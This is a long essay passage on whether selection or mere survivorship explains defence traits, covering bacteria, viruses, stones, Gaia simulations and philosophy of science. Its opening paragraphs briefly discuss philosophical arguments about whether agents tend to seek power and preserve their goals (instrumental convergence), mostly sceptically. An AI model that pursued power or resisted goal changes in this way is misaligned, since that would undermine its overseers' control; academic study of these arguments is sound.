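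But many positions can't be ranked by power without reference to what the agent wants. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one to a probability of 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does best in the first position, because it can be certain of avoiding that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome does best in the second, where its chance of getting it is 3/5 instead of 1/2. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, and may predict rather little in a world with many rivals.

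Gallow and Tarsney differ partly because of what they allow an agent to care about. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow's can also care about how they get there, so an agent might dislike interrupting its calculations to acquire resources. Tarsney accepts that such preferences would mean there is no goal that every agent must pursue, but he thinks random agents could still lean towards power on balance.

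Goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, also has critics. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that abandoning a goal does not amount to failing to take a required means to any goal the agent has. If the chess robot came to prefer draughts, it would no longer have the goal of playing chess, so it would not be failing to serve that goal. The philosopher Nate Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that existing accounts do not support dangerous convergence.

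The selection argument avoids these disputes because it makes no assumptions about rational choice. Its nearest counterpart to goal preservation is accurate copying. A lineage that copied its genes with too many errors would lose its defences within a few generations, so selection often favours accuracy. It doesn't favour perfect accuracy in influenza, because copying errors let the virus evade antibodies against last year's strains.

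## Does the filter act on the observer or on the replicators?

On both the deflationary view and the selection view, a filter limits which variants people find. The filter may leave the excluded variants alive, as a coarse net does with small fish, or kill them, as penicillin does with susceptible bacteria. Someone who observes only the variants that pass the filter could record the same data in both cases.

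### One set of numbers, three histories

Suppose a pond holds 10,000 microbes, each a different variant, and 100 of them have a thick coat that protects them from a poison. In one history nobody poisons the pond. A biologist drags a net through it. The coat makes a microbe bulky, so the net holds 90% of the coated microbes and only 1% of the bare ones. She catches 90 coated microbes and 99 bare ones, so 48% of her catch have coats. She counts them and puts them back, and 1% of the microbes in the pond still have coats.

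In another scenario, the poison gets into the pond. It spares 90% of the coated microbes and 1% of the bare ones, so 189 survive and 90 of them have coats. The coated share is again 48%, but now it is the share in the pond itself, so a net that held every survivor would give the same figure.

In the last history the poison does the same damage, and the survivors then divide until the pond holds 10,000 microbes again. The copies resemble the originals, so the share with coats stays at 48%. There are now about 4,762 coated microbes, up from 100.

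Repeating the procedure shows the difference:

| | Net | Poison | Poison, then copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share coated among those that got through once | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Coated microbes in the pond afterwards | 100 of 10,000 | 90 of 189 | 4,762 of 10,000 |
| Share coated among those that got through on a repeat | 48% | 99% | 99% |
| Coated microbes in the pond after the repeat | 100 of 10,000 | 81 of 82 | 9,879 of 10,000 |

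The pond does not change however often the biologist casts her net. Repeated poisoning makes coats nearly universal, but each dose also kills a tenth of the coated microbes. Without copying, fewer than one would be left on average after 44 doses. If the survivors copy themselves, the coated type fills the pond and stays there.

### Bayes' rule and the Price equation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the biologist's figure directly:

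P(coated | caught) = P(caught | coated) × P(coated) ÷ P(caught) = 0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0189 ≈ 0.476

The 0.0189 is the chance that the net holds a microbe picked at random. Earman treats selection effects in general this way, holding that people who take account of all their evidence, including the fact that a thing had to pass a filter before they could see it, need no further principle.

Biologists usually describe the poisoned pond with a different formula, which George Price, an American working on genetics in London, published in 1970. Let z be 1 for a coated microbe and 0 for a bare one. Let w be the number of microbes that each one leaves after the poisoning, counting itself if it survives. A bar over a letter means the average. The change in the coated share is then

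Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(wΔz) ÷ w̄

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when microbes with coats tend to leave more copies than microbes without. Biologists call the term that contains it the selection term. The other term, an average of w times Δz, accounts for copies that differ from their originals, and it is zero here. The covariance is 0.009 − 0.0189 × 0.01, or about 0.0088. Dividing it by the average w of 0.0189 gives 0.466, so the coated share rises by 46.6 percentage points, from 1% to 47.6%, the same share Bayes' rule gave for the net.

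Copying the survivors doesn't change this. Each of the 189 survivors leaves about 53 microbes, so the covariance and the average both grow about 53-fold and their ratio stays the same.

The agreement holds in general. Let p be the original share of coated microbes and w₁ their average w. The covariance is p(w₁ − w̄), so the new share is p + p(w₁ − w̄) ÷ w̄, which simplifies to pw₁ ÷ w̄. This expression is Bayes' rule if w is the chance of being caught instead of the number left alive.

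Price wanted his equation to apply this broadly. In an essay published in 1995, twenty years after his death, he counted the fossil record as an example of selection, because jawbones and teeth are found far more often than expected from their share of a skeleton. This kind of selection does not make jaws more common among living people.

So the algebra cannot settle whether a filter has changed the world or only the sample. Like the earlier odds formula, it holds whatever the facts are, so someone has to supply them. *Anthropic Principles*, a chapter on observation selection effects, quotes an example from the philosopher John Leslie in which three groups of four lions enter a wood and only eleven lions come out. Three times four is twelve, so the wood is risky to visit, but we can only infer this because someone counted the lions going in as well as coming out.

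### Counting bacteria before and after a virus

Biologists can count both ways with bacteria, which are cheap and divide several times a day. When a virus infects *Escherichia coli* in a flask, the cells burst and the cloudy liquid clears within hours. Later the liquid often turns cloudy again with bacteria that resist the virus, as do their descendants.

Everyone agreed that the virus killed the other cells, but they disputed where the resistant ones came from. Either a few cells had changed by chance before the virus arrived, and the virus revealed them by killing the rest, or contact with the virus gave a few cells, by chance, an immunity that they passed on. In the second case, the virus would be a source of defences as well as a filter.

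In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) found a way to decide between these hypotheses, even though no one at the time could see a resistant cell before the virus attacked. They worked out what each hypothesis implied for a set of cultures grown separately from a few hundred cells apiece and then exposed to the virus.

If immunity comes from contact, every cell has the same tiny chance of acquiring it, independently of its relatives. The number of resistant cells will then vary between cultures only by random sampling. Because resistance is rare, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) will be about equal to the mean.

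If resistance comes from earlier mutation, resistant cells occur in families. A mutation in the last generation before the test leaves about one resistant cell. A mutation ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand, but is about a thousand times less likely because the culture was a thousand times smaller. Most cultures will therefore have few or no resistant cells, and an occasional culture will have very many. Delbrück compared this to a slot machine in his mathematical treatment. Luria later recalled that the idea came to him at a faculty dance, where he watched a colleague play a slot machine and suddenly win.

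The introduction to a modern edition of the paper illustrates the effect of families with 64 bacteria, of which 12 are resistant. The resistant ones form one family of eight and one of four. If all 64 are mixed and split into eight groups, each group gets 1.5 resistant cells on average, with a variance also around 1.5. If the families stay together, the groups hold 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 resistant cells, so the mean is the same but the variance is 7.75.

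Luria first checked that his counting method added no variation of its own. He took ten samples from a single culture and found a mean of 16.7 resistant colonies and a variance of 15. Two more checks also gave variances no larger than chance would produce. Twelve separate cultures, by contrast, had a mean of 30 and a variance of 6,620. In the most informative experiment, with 87 cultures, the mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431. Of these cultures, 29 had no resistant cells, 17 had exactly one, and four had more than 200.

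The mutation theory fit the results well but not perfectly, since the cultures varied more than it predicted in almost every experiment. Luria and Delbrück suspected that mutations had happened unusually early in some cultures, perhaps because actively growing cells mutate more. The excess doesn't support the rival hypothesis, which predicted far too little variation.

The 29 cultures without resistant bacteria can also be used to estimate the chance that a new copy has the defence, which cannot be worked out from survivors alone. If mutations occur at random with an average of m per culture, a fraction e^(−m) of cultures will have none. Here 29 of 87 had none, so e^(−m) is one third and m is 1.10. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, so the rate is about three mutations to resistance per billion cell divisions. An estimate based on the average number of resistant cells was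 several times higher, because a few cultures with early mutations raised the average.

Resistant cells made up about one in eight million of the bacteria in these cultures before the attack and nearly all of those left after it.

The result depended partly on the choice of bacterium. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that another strain might have produced data that were harder to interpret, given what biologists have since learned about how bacteria resist viruses. Some bacteria cut out a piece of an invading virus's DNA and store it in their own. Daughter cells inherit the stored piece, which guides enzymes that destroy the same virus if it returns. This system, CRISPR, fits the hypothesis of acquired immunity. The deflationary argument needs the premise that variants arise without regard to whether they will last, which is false for this defence, so the argument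 has to make an exception here.

### Killing a copy and keeping the original

Statistical arguments about unseen families left some biologists unpersuaded. *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants* (Lederberg and Lederberg, 1952) describes a more direct method. The Lederbergs spread bacteria on a dish of plain jelly and let them grow into a continuous film. They then pressed the dish onto velveteen, whose pile picked up cells from every part of the film, and pressed the velveteen onto several dishes coated with virus. Each coated dish received a copy of the film with the cells in the same arrangement.

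Nearly all the cells on the coated dishes died. If contact with the virus had created resistance at random, the few surviving colonies would have appeared in different places on each dish. In several experiments, at least half of the colonies, and often nearly all, were in matching positions. The resistant families must already have been at those spots on the plain dish.

The Lederbergs then went back to the plain dish, which contained no virus, and took cells from one of the matching spots. Most of these cells were not resistant, but the resistant ones were about a hundred times more common than before. They grew the mixture, spread it on a fresh dish and repeated the process. After about four rounds they had pure resistant colonies whose ancestors had never been exposed to the virus. After growing two such lines for about 100 more generations, they tested 886 colonies from one and 447 from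 the other, and all were resistant. The same procedure with the antibiotic streptomycin took six rounds, and all 239 colonies tested kept their resistance.

The Lederbergs used the virus to sample the population, so it acted like the net in the pond example rather than the poison. It killed only copies, while the original population, including the bacteria vulnerable to the virus, stayed alive on the plain dish for comparison. The composition of that population did not change until the Lederbergs began picking cells from it. So certain bacteria had the defence before any filter acted on them, and neither the defence nor its rarity depended on the observer.

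Biologists still use both methods, partly because researchers keep proposing that stress induces useful mutations. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* concerns a soil bacterium that had lost the ability to live on benzoate but sometimes regained it. One theory held that starvation induced the necessary change. Replica plating, a fluctuation test and a third method all indicated that the change came from rare DNA duplications that occurred while food was still plentiful.

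### Losers that had the useful trait

In the invented pond, microbes are either coated or bare, and a coated microbe has a 90% chance of surviving. Real populations contain many useful variants at once that compete with each other.

Levy, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative evolutionary dynamics using high-resolution lineage tracking*, inserted a different short DNA sequence into each of about 500,000 yeast lineages and grew them together. By sequencing these tags at intervals, they measured each lineage's share of the population, including lineages that were dying out. An ordinary genetic survey would have missed the dying lineages because it detects only variants that have already become fairly common.

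In the experiment, most lineages with a beneficial mutation never rose above extremely low frequencies. Mutations with small benefits took the lead early, in much the same way in each replicate population. Rarer mutations with large benefits then overtook them, and because these were rare, the replicates began to differ.

Kuo and Kryazhimskiy (2025), in *A Bayesian filtering method for estimating the fitness effects*, show that the usual way of analysing such data can be biased under some conditions, because chance and measurement error also change the counts, and they propose a different method. This is a reason for caution about the exact size of the benefits, but probably not about the general picture that many useful mutations arise and most of them fail.

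Even without strong competitors, a new mutation can easily die out by chance while only a few cells carry it. In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that the probability that a single new mutant with a small advantage avoids dying out this way is about twice that advantage. A mutant that leaves 5% more offspring than its rivals therefore has only about a 10% chance of becoming established.

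In the yeast, many of the missing variants had something useful and lost anyway, whereas the survivorship reading describes them as lacking a defence. Survivors therefore give a distorted idea of how often defences arise, and they also make the typical defence look stronger than it is, because weak defences are underrepresented among them.

Some variants, at the other extreme, never replicate at all. To count these in a virus, researchers have to make the mutations themselves rather than wait for them to appear. One group built 91 mutants of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects cattle and horses. Each mutant had one letter of its genome changed, and the group measured how well it grew in cell culture. They chose the change at random for 48 of the mutants. Up to 40% of the random changes were lethal, meaning the virus could not grow at all. The harmful changes that were not lethal reduced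 fitness by about 19% on average.

The other 43 mutants carried changes that virologists had already seen in wild or laboratory strains. As the group expected, the spread of their effects differed from that of the random mutants. Virologists can record a change only if some virus survived with it, so the recorded changes had passed through a filter that the random ones had not.

Similar experiments on other viruses give comparable results. Across five viruses that infect bacteria, plants or animals, between 20% and 41% of single-letter changes were lethal, and the rest reduced fitness by 10% to 13% on average. A large fraction of variants therefore disappear before any antibody or drug can act on them, and a collection of viruses taken from patients would contain almost none of these variants. The experiments measured growth in favourable conditions, so they do not show how often a mutation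 creates a defence.

### Patterns that come from the observer

In all these experiments the filter removed variants from the population, so bacterial resistance is not an observation selection effect. Some patterns in biology do come largely from where people look.

For a long time, virologists looked for viruses in sick people, sick animals and damaged crops, or watched for cells that died in culture, so they were likely to miss a virus that caused no illness. In 1997, Japanese researchers investigating a case of hepatitis found torque teno virus in the patient's blood. Later surveys found it or its relatives in most people tested, in every part of the world, and nobody has shown that it causes any disease. It is one of the most common viruses in humans, but it had gone unnoticed because it caused no obvious illness.

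This bias doesn't simply favour the survivorship reading, because the old search method picked out viruses by the harm they did rather than by how long they lasted. If anything, it hid some of the most successful ones, such as torque teno virus, which often stays in the blood for years. It also led people to overestimate how often viruses last by fighting their hosts.

Sampling can make antibiotic resistance look more common than it is, as the survivorship reading suggests. Suppose 5% of 10,000 infections in a city are resistant to the usual drug, and doctors send a sample to the laboratory only if the drug fails. It fails in 90% of the resistant infections, and in 10% of the others for unrelated reasons, such as patients who stop taking it. The laboratory receives 450 resistant samples and 950 ordinary ones and reports that 32% of infections are resistant. A survey of all patients would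 correct the figure to 5%, but it would still find 500 people with resistant infections.

In the fossil record, large groups of animals often seem to begin with a burst of new species and then produce them more slowly. Palaeontologists have looked for causes, such as empty habitats that new species could fill. In 2018 the palaeontologist Graham Budd and the mathematician Richard Mann argued that much of the pattern could be a survivorship effect called the push of the past.

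If every species splits in two at a constant rate of 0.51 per million years and goes extinct at a constant rate of 0.50, the number of species grows on average by only 1% per million years. A new group begins as one species, so it can easily die out early, and only about 2% of new groups escape extinction for good. Those that do are mostly groups that happened to split early and often. In the surviving groups, the founding species splits at an average rate of 1.01 per million years, about twice the true rate, and never goes extinct before splitting. As a group gets bigger, its survival depends less on luck, and its growth falls back towards 1%.

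A palaeontologist who studies only groups with living members will see them diversify quickly and then slow down, even if the rates of splitting and extinction never changed. The extinctions are as real as those in the poisoned pond, but the surviving groups had no feature that made them split faster, so their early speed does not continue. In contrast, a coat that saved a microbe from one dose of poison also helps it survive the next. In Price's equation, the covariance between early growth and survival is large, but the term for the difference between ancestors and descendants cancels it.

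That suggests a practical test for any alleged persistence trait when the non-survivors can't be examined. If the survivors share a feature only because of luck or sampling, it should not help them when the same hazard returns. In the Lederbergs' dishes, the bacteria survived the returning hazard in all 1,333 cases.

### A lineage without visible losers

For most of evolutionary history, no one can run such a test or count the variants that failed. Philosophers disagree about what an observer in this position can infer. Ian Hacking imagined a gambler who walks into a room, sees somebody roll a double six and concludes there have probably been many rolls that evening. The gambler is mistaken, because the chance of a double six on that roll was one in 36 whatever happened earlier.

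*Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* changes the story so that the gambler has to wait outside until a double six comes up. Because he knows this rule, he can now reasonably infer that there were other rolls he did not see. With one roll, his chance of getting in is one in 36, while with 25 rolls it is slightly better than even. Being inside therefore favours 25 rolls over one by a factor of about 18.

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has described a bacterial version of the problem. We can trace the ancestors of one living bacterium back, cell by cell, through all the useful mutations they acquired. If those ancestors always lived among competitors, and each time a cell acquired a useful mutation its descendants replaced all the rest, we would know nothing about the cells they replaced. Our account would describe only the winners and the adaptations they gained, and it would be the same if the losers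 had never lived.

Doolittle grants that the losing lineages make the story plausible, and that whether we call the process selection seems to depend on them. If there had only ever been a single line of cells, its chance of collecting so many useful mutations would have been absurdly small but not zero, and he argues that the existence of today's bacterium overrides the improbability.

The gambler example shows why it is a mistake to stop there. Suppose the ancestors needed ten mutations in turn, and any one line of cells had a one in a thousand chance of acquiring each in the time available. The probability that a single line would acquire all ten is one in 10^30. If a million lines competed at each stage, about a thousand of them would acquire the next mutation, so the whole series would be practically certain. The bacterium exists in both cases, but its existence is overwhelming evidence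 that many lines competed, unless there is a strong independent reason to believe there was only one.

The bacterium would also be unsurprising if 10^30 solitary lines had started in separate places, nearly all had failed, and biologists were looking at one that survived. No line would then have competed with any other, and the explanation would depend entirely on which line had someone to examine it. Cosmologists use this kind of anthropic reasoning. It needs vastly more attempts than the crowded history, where ten million are enough because each winner's descendants fill the space the losers leave.

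Doolittle recognises that his thought experiment may look anthropic at this point, and suggests that the boundary between anthropic and selectionist thinking is negotiable. The same arithmetic applies to the net and the poison, which gives him some support. He also has a reason to want the boundary to be negotiable, since he believes that selection by survival can act on the Earth's whole biosphere, which has no competitors and has never had offspring.

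## Can survival without copying build a defence?

Neither the Earth's biosphere nor a stone on a beach has ever had offspring. Surf wears away the soft stones and leaves the hard ones. Hardness protects a stone from the surf, so it is a defence trait in the plainest sense. But the waves didn't make the stones hard, so the example shows only that a filter can preserve an existing defence by removing whatever lacks it.

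### Whether hardness has a function

Philosophers argue about these stones because of the selected-effect theory of function, under which a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thudding noise, but only the pumping helped the animal's ancestors leave descendants, so only pumping is its function.

The philosopher Justin Garson extended this account to things that last without reproducing. His main case is the developing brain, which forms more synapses (connections between nerve cells) than it keeps and loses those that are seldom active. Garson argues that if a synapse lasts because of what it does, it acquires a function, even though it leaves no copies of itself.

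By the same reasoning, a stone's hardness should have the function of resisting erosion. Garson disagrees, arguing that selection happens only in populations, whose members must affect one another's chances. Activity in one synapse can trigger the loss of another, whereas a stone on a beach makes no difference to how fast its neighbour wears down. Karen Neander suggested a harder case, a pile of stones that jostle as the waves break, so that the soft ones wear down faster. Garson replied that each stone touches only a few others, too few for the pile to count as a population.

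Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, replies with an example of stones small enough for each wave to lift and mix, so that in time every stone knocks against many others. By Garson's test, these stones would form a population and have functions, while a pile of larger stones would not, although hardness protects both in the same way. Bourrat adds that biologists do not generally require members of a population to interact. For example, one of two plants at the edge of a desert may withstand drought better without affecting the other.

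Bourrat's argument is the stronger one here, and an older example also supports him. In 1989 the biologist Leigh Van Valen described how, as granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay while its quartz grains survive. Water carries the grains along rivers and shores, where they make up most beaches. Van Valen called this natural selection in the nonliving world, and even creative, because it produces beaches. He granted that the lack of reproduction limits what this sort of evolution can do.

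Bourrat concludes that resisting erosion is a function of a stone's hardness, but a much weaker one than pumping blood is for a heart. He suggests measuring the difference by how far selection has adapted each trait, perhaps with the Price equation. But for a single round of filtering, that equation gives the same figure whether or not the survivors are copied, so any difference would have to show up over many rounds.

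### A filter with nothing new to act on

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains why many rounds achieve so little on a beach. If nothing multiplies, differences in survival can only make the collection smaller. He calls this a low-powered Darwinian process that cannot explain where traits come from. Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, finds selection without reproduction uninteresting for much the same reason. Atoms differ in their chances of decaying and buildings in their chances of being demolished, but he does not expect these differences to produce adaptations.

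A dice game shows the limit exactly. Arthur and Nicholson (2024), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, imagine rolling a large number of dice once each. Each die stays in the game for as many steps as the number it shows, so the ones leave after the first step, the twos after the second, and so on. With ten-sided dice, the average starts at 5.5. At step t, the average among the remaining dice is (10 + t) ÷ 2, which is 7.5 at step five and 10 at step ten. After that, no dice are left.

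Arthur and Nicholson call this rise a sampling artefact, and no die ever changed its number. But the low dice did drop out, like the bare microbes in the poisoned pond, so the survivors are more durable on average than the original set. The filter cannot produce an eleven, because no die started with that number.

In 2014 Doolittle replied to Godfrey-Smith and Okasha that the objection fits atoms better than it fits living things. A uranium atom that has lasted four billion years is no more durable than when it formed, and a building gets stronger only if somebody works on it. A community of species, however, keeps changing while it lasts. Among many such communities, those that last longest are likely to have picked up features that help them last. He therefore thinks selection by survival could act on a whole biosphere.

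Doolittle's best example is gene transfer between bacteria. Viruses and other mobile pieces of DNA carry genes from one species to another, which lets bacterial communities adjust quickly to drastic changes in their surroundings. A biosphere where this happens should last longer than one where it does not. But gene transfer probably evolved because it helped the mobile DNA to spread. Survival may explain why long-lasting biospheres have gene transfer, but not how it arose. Doolittle accepts that explaining how a trait arose may require selection at a lower level, which in this case is selection among pieces of mobile DNA.

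Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, agree with Doolittle that selection by survival explains little unless the things that survive also change. Without such change, they regard it as almost a tautology. They also think it doesn't matter whether the process is called Darwinian. Their main complaint is that Doolittle's models are verbal, and they think his case would be stronger if he had solved or simulated them.

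### Simulations with and without new variation

According to the Gaia hypothesis, living things and their surroundings interact in ways that keep the Earth favourable to life. Arthur and Nicholson (2019), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, tested whether survival alone could produce such a result. They simulated ecosystems that did not reproduce, although the individuals in them did. Each ecosystem started with 500 individuals. At each step, the computer picked an individual, which reproduced with a probability that depended on crowding and on whether the other species present helped or harmed it. The computer then picked another individual at random and removed it with a probability of 20%.

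The test of selection by survival started with the 500 individuals divided among several species, and the mutation rate was set to zero so that no new species could arise. It used 1,000 simulated ecosystems for each starting number of species. Among the surviving ecosystems, the average population, the number of main species and a measure of how much the species improved one another's surroundings all rose over time. These averages rose because the smaller ecosystems died out through chance fluctuations, leaving the larger ones to make up the average, and not because individual ecosystems were improving.

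The results were different when the researchers switched mutation on and started each ecosystem with a single species. New species now arose within each ecosystem, and occasionally one disrupted the existing arrangement and a new arrangement formed. Across 1,000 runs, average population and diversity kept rising, but more and more slowly, and these upheavals became rarer. Most of the ecosystems survived to the end, so the loss of weak ones could not explain the rise. Arthur and Nicholson attribute it to the many rare species that each ecosystem carried through an upheaval. A larger ecosystem had more of these species available to form the next arrangement, so that arrangement tended to be more stable.

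They treat this reserve as a kind of memory, and their dice game has a version of it. Suppose a ten-sided die shows each number it rolls for that many steps, then is rolled again. An observer who looks at a random moment will see 7 on average, because higher numbers stay up longer. That average remains 7 however long the game lasts. Now suppose the die starts with one side and gains another each time it shows its highest number. The expected number then rises over time, although the die is never copied. At step t it is about (2∛(6t) + 1) ÷ 3, which is 12 after a thousand steps and 121 after a million.

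Something that lasts without copying itself can also come to have something like a weapon. Nutrients such as nitrogen circulate because different microbes convert them from one form to another. In *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) simulated an invented nutrient that microbes could recycle by two overlapping routes. The by-products of one route slowly used up a chemical reservoir, and when it ran out, the climate shifted abruptly and suppressed a species that the other route needed. The first route generally displaced the second when this feedback was strong, based on averages over 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

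Boyle and colleagues see a parallel in the rise of oxygen. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis eventually made most of the planet uninhabitable for microbes that depended on older ways of living. The oxygen was a waste product, and the microbes that released it gained nothing at the time from its later effect on their rivals. But it kept the old system from displacing the new one.

The simulated weapon was just as accidental, and it depended on timing. In one pair of runs, the first route won when the climate changed ten times more slowly than the organisms, but nothing happened when it changed twenty times more slowly. Boyle and colleagues used a separate model to estimate the probability of the whole sequence at roughly 1 in 20, which they call their best guess. They also acknowledge a "variation supply problem". Unless things are copied with mutations, selection may be able to sort only the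 variation that was there at the start. In their model, the microbes supply new variation in the ordinary way, but Boyle and colleagues still say the process is not like the gradual building of complex adaptations.

*How Information Evolves* (Adler, 2026) simulates strings of the letters A, B and C instead of organisms. In each generation the program adds five single letters and joins 100 randomly chosen pairs of strings. ABCABA lasts 100 generations, ABA and ABC last 50, AB and BC last 30, and every other string disappears after one. In the control version, every string disappears after one generation.

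Adler used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the population was spread over different strings. Entropy is 6 bits for 64 equally common strings and falls by one bit each time that number halves. With unequal lifetimes, it fell from about 6 bits to about 4, equivalent to 16 equally common strings. It fell to about 3 bits in a version where the program recombined parts of strings instead of joining them end to end. In the control, entropy stayed high.

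No string in this simulation acts as a template for another. AB becomes common because it lasts. Because it is common, it takes part in more joins, so longer strings containing AB form more often. The makeup of the population therefore partly reflects which strings lasted earlier. In *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026), Adler claims this is selection pressure without copying, but says it does not establish open-ended evolution.

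Even the narrower claim needs care, because the two versions differed in average lifetime as well as in how equal the lifetimes were. Strings in the control lasted only one generation. A control in which every string lasted 30 generations would have separated these effects. Adler also chose the lifetimes by hand, and the most durable string, ABCABA, is ABC followed by ABA, which are both durable too. The simulation shows that a population can build more durable strings from durable parts without copying, but only with lifetimes chosen to make this possible.

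### Memory in place of copying

Arthur (2026) generalises the idea of memory in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, arguing that cumulative selection can happen without copies or a population. It needs a system whose features vary at random, some states that last longer than others, and enough continuity that each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. Populations of reproducing organisms meet these conditions, and some single things can too.

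His illustration, adapted from Dawkins, uses a single lock that is never copied. The lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and one 23-letter sequence opens it. Somebody who spins all the wheels at random once a second can expect to wait about 10^25 years. Suppose instead that each wheel stops for good when it reaches the right letter. The expected wait is then about ten minutes if the letters have to be found in order from left to right, and about a minute and a half, by Arthur's formula, if they can be found in any order.

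Large numbers are a poor substitute for this continuity. With a billion random guesses, one can expect to match a sequence of about six letters. A billion guesses at each of a billion locks would extend this to only about twelve letters. For the same reason, Arthur rejects the idea that a complex, self-regulating biosphere arose by luck somewhere among the galaxy's planets.

He groups Van Valen's quartz grains with beads falling through a stack of increasingly fine sieves, where only the smallest beads reach the bottom. The sieves sort the beads very well but don't change the size of any bead. In its simplest form, selection by survival also sorts things without changing them.

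Arthur's real examples include Pando, an aspen grove in Utah that covers about 40 hectares and grows from a single root system. New stems come up within 30 or 40 metres of existing ones, and those on good soil last longer, so the grove becomes dense where conditions suit it. If stems could come up anywhere, they would reach good soil only by luck. Critics reply that a new stem is as much a copy as a daughter bacterium, and Arthur accepts that Pando alone would not require a new theory. His case for selection without copying is stronger for the lock, where nothing multiplies.

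But no spin can destroy the lock, an advantage few natural things have. Arthur notes that one could add the condition that variations must not kill the system, which is hard for a single thing to meet. In the experiments on vesicular stomatitis virus, up to 40% of random single-letter changes were lethal. A lone object that had to undergo ten changes with that risk would have about a 0.6% chance of surviving them all (0.6^10). If a million copies each underwent one such change, about 600,000 would survive.

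### A defence that needs three changes

Suppose a defence requires three changes, each of which arises in one copy in 100,000, and each generation has a million copies. If all three must arise at once in the same copy, the chance for any one copy is 1 in 10^15. The chance that it happens anywhere among the million copies is one in a billion per generation, so the expected wait is about a billion generations.

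Now suppose that each change by itself gives its bearer 5% more offspring. About ten copies acquire the first change in every generation. By Haldane's rule, about one in ten of these new lines becomes established, or roughly one per generation. An established line then takes about 570 generations to spread from one copy to almost the whole population.

Once the first change has spread, nearly every copy has it, so the second no longer has to arise at the same time. About ten carriers of the second change arise every generation, and after that change spreads, about ten carriers of the third. All three changes are nearly universal in under 2,000 generations, more than 500,000 times sooner than if they had to arise together. Bourrat argues that multiplication matters because the spread of a useful change alters the background against which later changes occur.

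Another comparison, suggested by Arthur's argument, is with a million things that are never copied but keep any change they acquire. If none of them ever disappeared, one would probably have all three changes after about 1,000 generations. That supports his view that memory accounts for much of the result, but with no filter, the changes would have come together by accumulation alone.

The prospects are much worse with a filter. Suppose 1% of these things disappear in each generation, so that they last 100 generations on average. The probability that even one of the million ever acquires all three changes is about 0.6%. (This is a million × 6 × 0.001³, where 0.001 is the chance of acquiring a given change in an average lifetime and the 6 allows for the few things that last much longer.) Even if each change halved the risk of disappearing, the probability would be only about 5%. A filter removes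 things along with whatever changes they have accumulated. Copying replaces what is lost with copies of the survivors, so the collection keeps its size and its useful changes.

Copying helps much less if the changes are useless until all of them are present. Arthur compares the problem to turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, with a real word at every step. The route through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL works, but it would be closed if one of those words did not exist. Influenza has an open route because each altered spot on its surface lets it infect a few more people. Smallpox had no such route past the vaccine because no single change was enough to escape it.

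Survivorship alone can therefore explain a defence when the complete defence is likely to be present among the variants before the filter acts, as with hard stones, quartz grains and the resistant bacteria in Luria's cultures. Copying had made those cultures large enough to contain a few resistant cells, but no earlier virus had to select for partly resistant ones.

Survival without copying fails to explain intricate defences such as the smallpox protein that disabled complement or the CRISPR system of bacteria. No realistic number of separate attempts would be likely to produce either in one step. Many viruses and bacteria without these defences may well have died out, but that explains only why the defences are common. Their origin requires a long series of partial versions, each useful enough to spread by copying before the next change arose.

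## Does selection explain why a particular replicator has its defence?

In Luria and Delbrück's cultures, a virus killed nearly all the bacteria, leaving only resistant cells. The virus explains why every surviving cell is resistant, but it doesn't seem to explain why any particular one is. That cell's ancestor had mutated before the virus arrived, so the cell would have been resistant without the virus.

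Elliott Sober made this point in 1984 with the example of a classroom, which Cheng (2025) retells in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*. A school admits children to a room only if they can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why all the children in the room can read that well, but not why Sam, one of them, can. If the school dropped the rule, Sam would read just as well, though some of the children around him might not. To explain Sam's reading, one would have to look at his lessons and his home.

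Sober concluded that natural selection can explain how common a trait is in a population, but not why a given individual has it. According to this position, which philosophers call the negative view, inheritance, mutation and development explain an individual's traits.

### The red-haired club and successful theories

Peter Lipton used a similar example against van Fraassen, who had argued that current scientific theories are successful because unsuccessful ones were eliminated. If a club admits only people with red hair, its rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why any particular member does. Stathis Psillos added that a member's genes explain their red hair. He argued that, similarly, a theory succeeds because it is approximately true, which also explains why it keeps succeeding in new tests.

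K. Brad Wray's defence of van Fraassen largely accepts the distinction. Van der Merwe (2023) explains in *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science* that Wray aims to explain why we have successful theories at all, not why a particular theory succeeds or what successful theories have in common. A theory only has to do better than its rivals, by standards that scientists set. Van der Merwe suspects that the two sides are partly talking past each other, which seems right, since a selectionist who wants to explain only the group can't be faulted for leaving the individual member unexplained.

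Some philosophers see the two explanations as rivals and others as complementary. *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science* objects that the complementary reading, which it attributes to Lee, assumes the realist explanation is true. This difficulty does not arise for influenza, because virologists can examine the surface protein directly. They can say both that antibodies removed the competing variants and that this variant has a protein the antibodies don't fit.

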